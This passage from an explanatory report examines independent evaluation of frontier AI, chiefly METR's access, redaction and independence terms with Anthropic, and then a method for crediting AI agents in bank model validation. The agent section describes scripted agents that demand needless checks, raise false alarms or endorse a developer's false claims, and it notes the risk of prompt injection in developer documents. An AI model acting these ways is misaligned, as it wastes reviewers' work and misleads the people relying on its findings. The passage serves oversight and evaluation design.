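METR (2026) did some of its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release. Anthropic gave it access to the model for 10 business days, with the model's reasoning visible, along with scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR wasn't paid. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto or redact their review but made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions. Knowing about a veto can still influence reviewers as they write.

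The terms changed again in October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, which would publish its results. Anthropic said evaluators need, among other things, expertise and independence, which includes owning no shares in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. It also cites the policy chief of Hugging Face, another AI company, who argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

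Wider access allowed a deeper investigation, published in November, in which METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which included training metrics, internal benchmark scores, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR provided real challenge by publicly disagreeing with the company about whether those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which METR thought plausible.

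Readers can't check much of the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it used that right. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wants Congress to see the full report.

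In September, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Cotra thinks outsiders will have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but shouldn't have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. Publishing the evidence would also make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. The November report fell well short of this standard, although it at least told readers that important evidence was missing.

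Reviews that cover several companies can be more fragile. Any company could withdraw partway through the review for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Companies could also redact their own private information, and METR disclosed redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. But METR sent companies the draft a week before publication as a notice, without asking for approval, so they could not veto the conclusions.

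Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. The code makes exceptions for models that are similar to ones already shown to be safe, and for companies that search early but can't find a qualified evaluator. It gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, twice as long as METR had for Mythos 5.1. Signing is voluntary, and the company appoints the evaluator.

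In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, went further and outlined US legislation that would include testing, auditing and evaluators embedded in the companies. Legal requirements would make it harder for a company to end a review that was going badly, but they wouldn't by themselves prevent it from choosing a lenient reviewer.

None of METR's arrangements with Anthropic has the main features of the Gujarat reform, in which someone other than the audited company assigned the auditor and a common pool paid the fee. METR worked on Mythos 5.1 unpaid, which removed one financial incentive, but it still depended on Anthropic for access. A bank's validator faces a milder version of the same problem when a vendor decides what the bank may see.

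### AI-assisted validators

Validation takes a lot of staff time, so banks may want AI agents to read the documents, run tests and draft findings. Before they rely on an agent, they need to know what it adds. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) points out that comparing AI-assisted validation with purely manual work can mislead. If a bank digitises its records, automates some ordinary tests and adds an agent all at once, the agent may get credit for faults that the ordinary tests found.

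Ahmadi Achachlouei's remedy is to compare the agent with a workflow that uses no language model. This workflow keeps dated records, runs a fixed set of tests and leaves approval to people. The agent is credited with detecting a fault only if the workflow hasn't already reported it. If an ordinary test could catch a fault that the agent found, the bank adds that test to the workflow for the next round, and the agent has to outperform the stronger version.

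To test the scoring, Ahmadi Achachlouei built six versions of an invented credit scorecard. Four contain five faults in all, and two have none, though one of these includes harmless changes as decoys. The ordinary workflow reports three of the faults, and the other two take more judgement. In one, the developer claims that the scorecard predicts defaults well, although one group of borrowers had 45 defaults against an expected 20. In the other, a study of the scorecard's inputs leaves out evidence needed to judge its effect on different groups.

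Five simple programs then played the part of the agent, each following a fixed script:

| Scripted program | Versions judged correctly | Faults found | Faults found beyond the workflow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | None, by design |
| Repeats the workflow's report | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | Adds nothing |
| Asks for more checks everywhere | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 12 unnecessary actions |
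| Reports harmless changes as faults | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 9 false alarms on 14 decoys |
| Believes the developer | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | Endorses all 3 false claims |

The first two columns of scores don't distinguish the four flawed programs, although a bank would reject each for a different reason. A program's simple score can also rise when the program hasn't changed. When Ahmadi Achachlouei gave the workflow a test that caught the unexpected defaults, the score of the program that only repeats the workflow's report rose from 4 of 6 versions to 5 of 6.

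No real agent took part. The same author wrote the scorecard, the scripts and the marking rules, so the experiment shows that the scoring can separate known kinds of bad behaviour, not that any agent is useful. The scoring needed several repairs. Earlier versions passed all their own checks but had nine defects between them, such as giving credit to a response in the right format without judging what it said. Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes a pilot with a real agent and 12 new families of cases. Even if the agent made no serious errors in any of the 12, its true rate of such errors could be as high as 22%.

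The costs could rule out an agent as well. In Ahmadi Achachlouei's example, an agent costs $100,000 to set up and $100 per review, and staff time costs $150 an hour. With 10 reviews, it has to save

(100,000 ÷ 10 + 100) ÷ 150 ≈ 67 hours

on each one to break even, after counting the time people spend checking its work. With 50 reviews, 14 hours is enough. Marking the 500 fresh answers for the card-dispute assistant takes 50 hours, so at 10 reviews an agent couldn't pay for itself even if it did all the marking perfectly.

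Ahmadi Achachlouei wouldn't let an agent waive tests, set severity, approve a model or close a finding. The agent should also treat the developer's documents as evidence and never as instructions, because they could contain a prompt injection.
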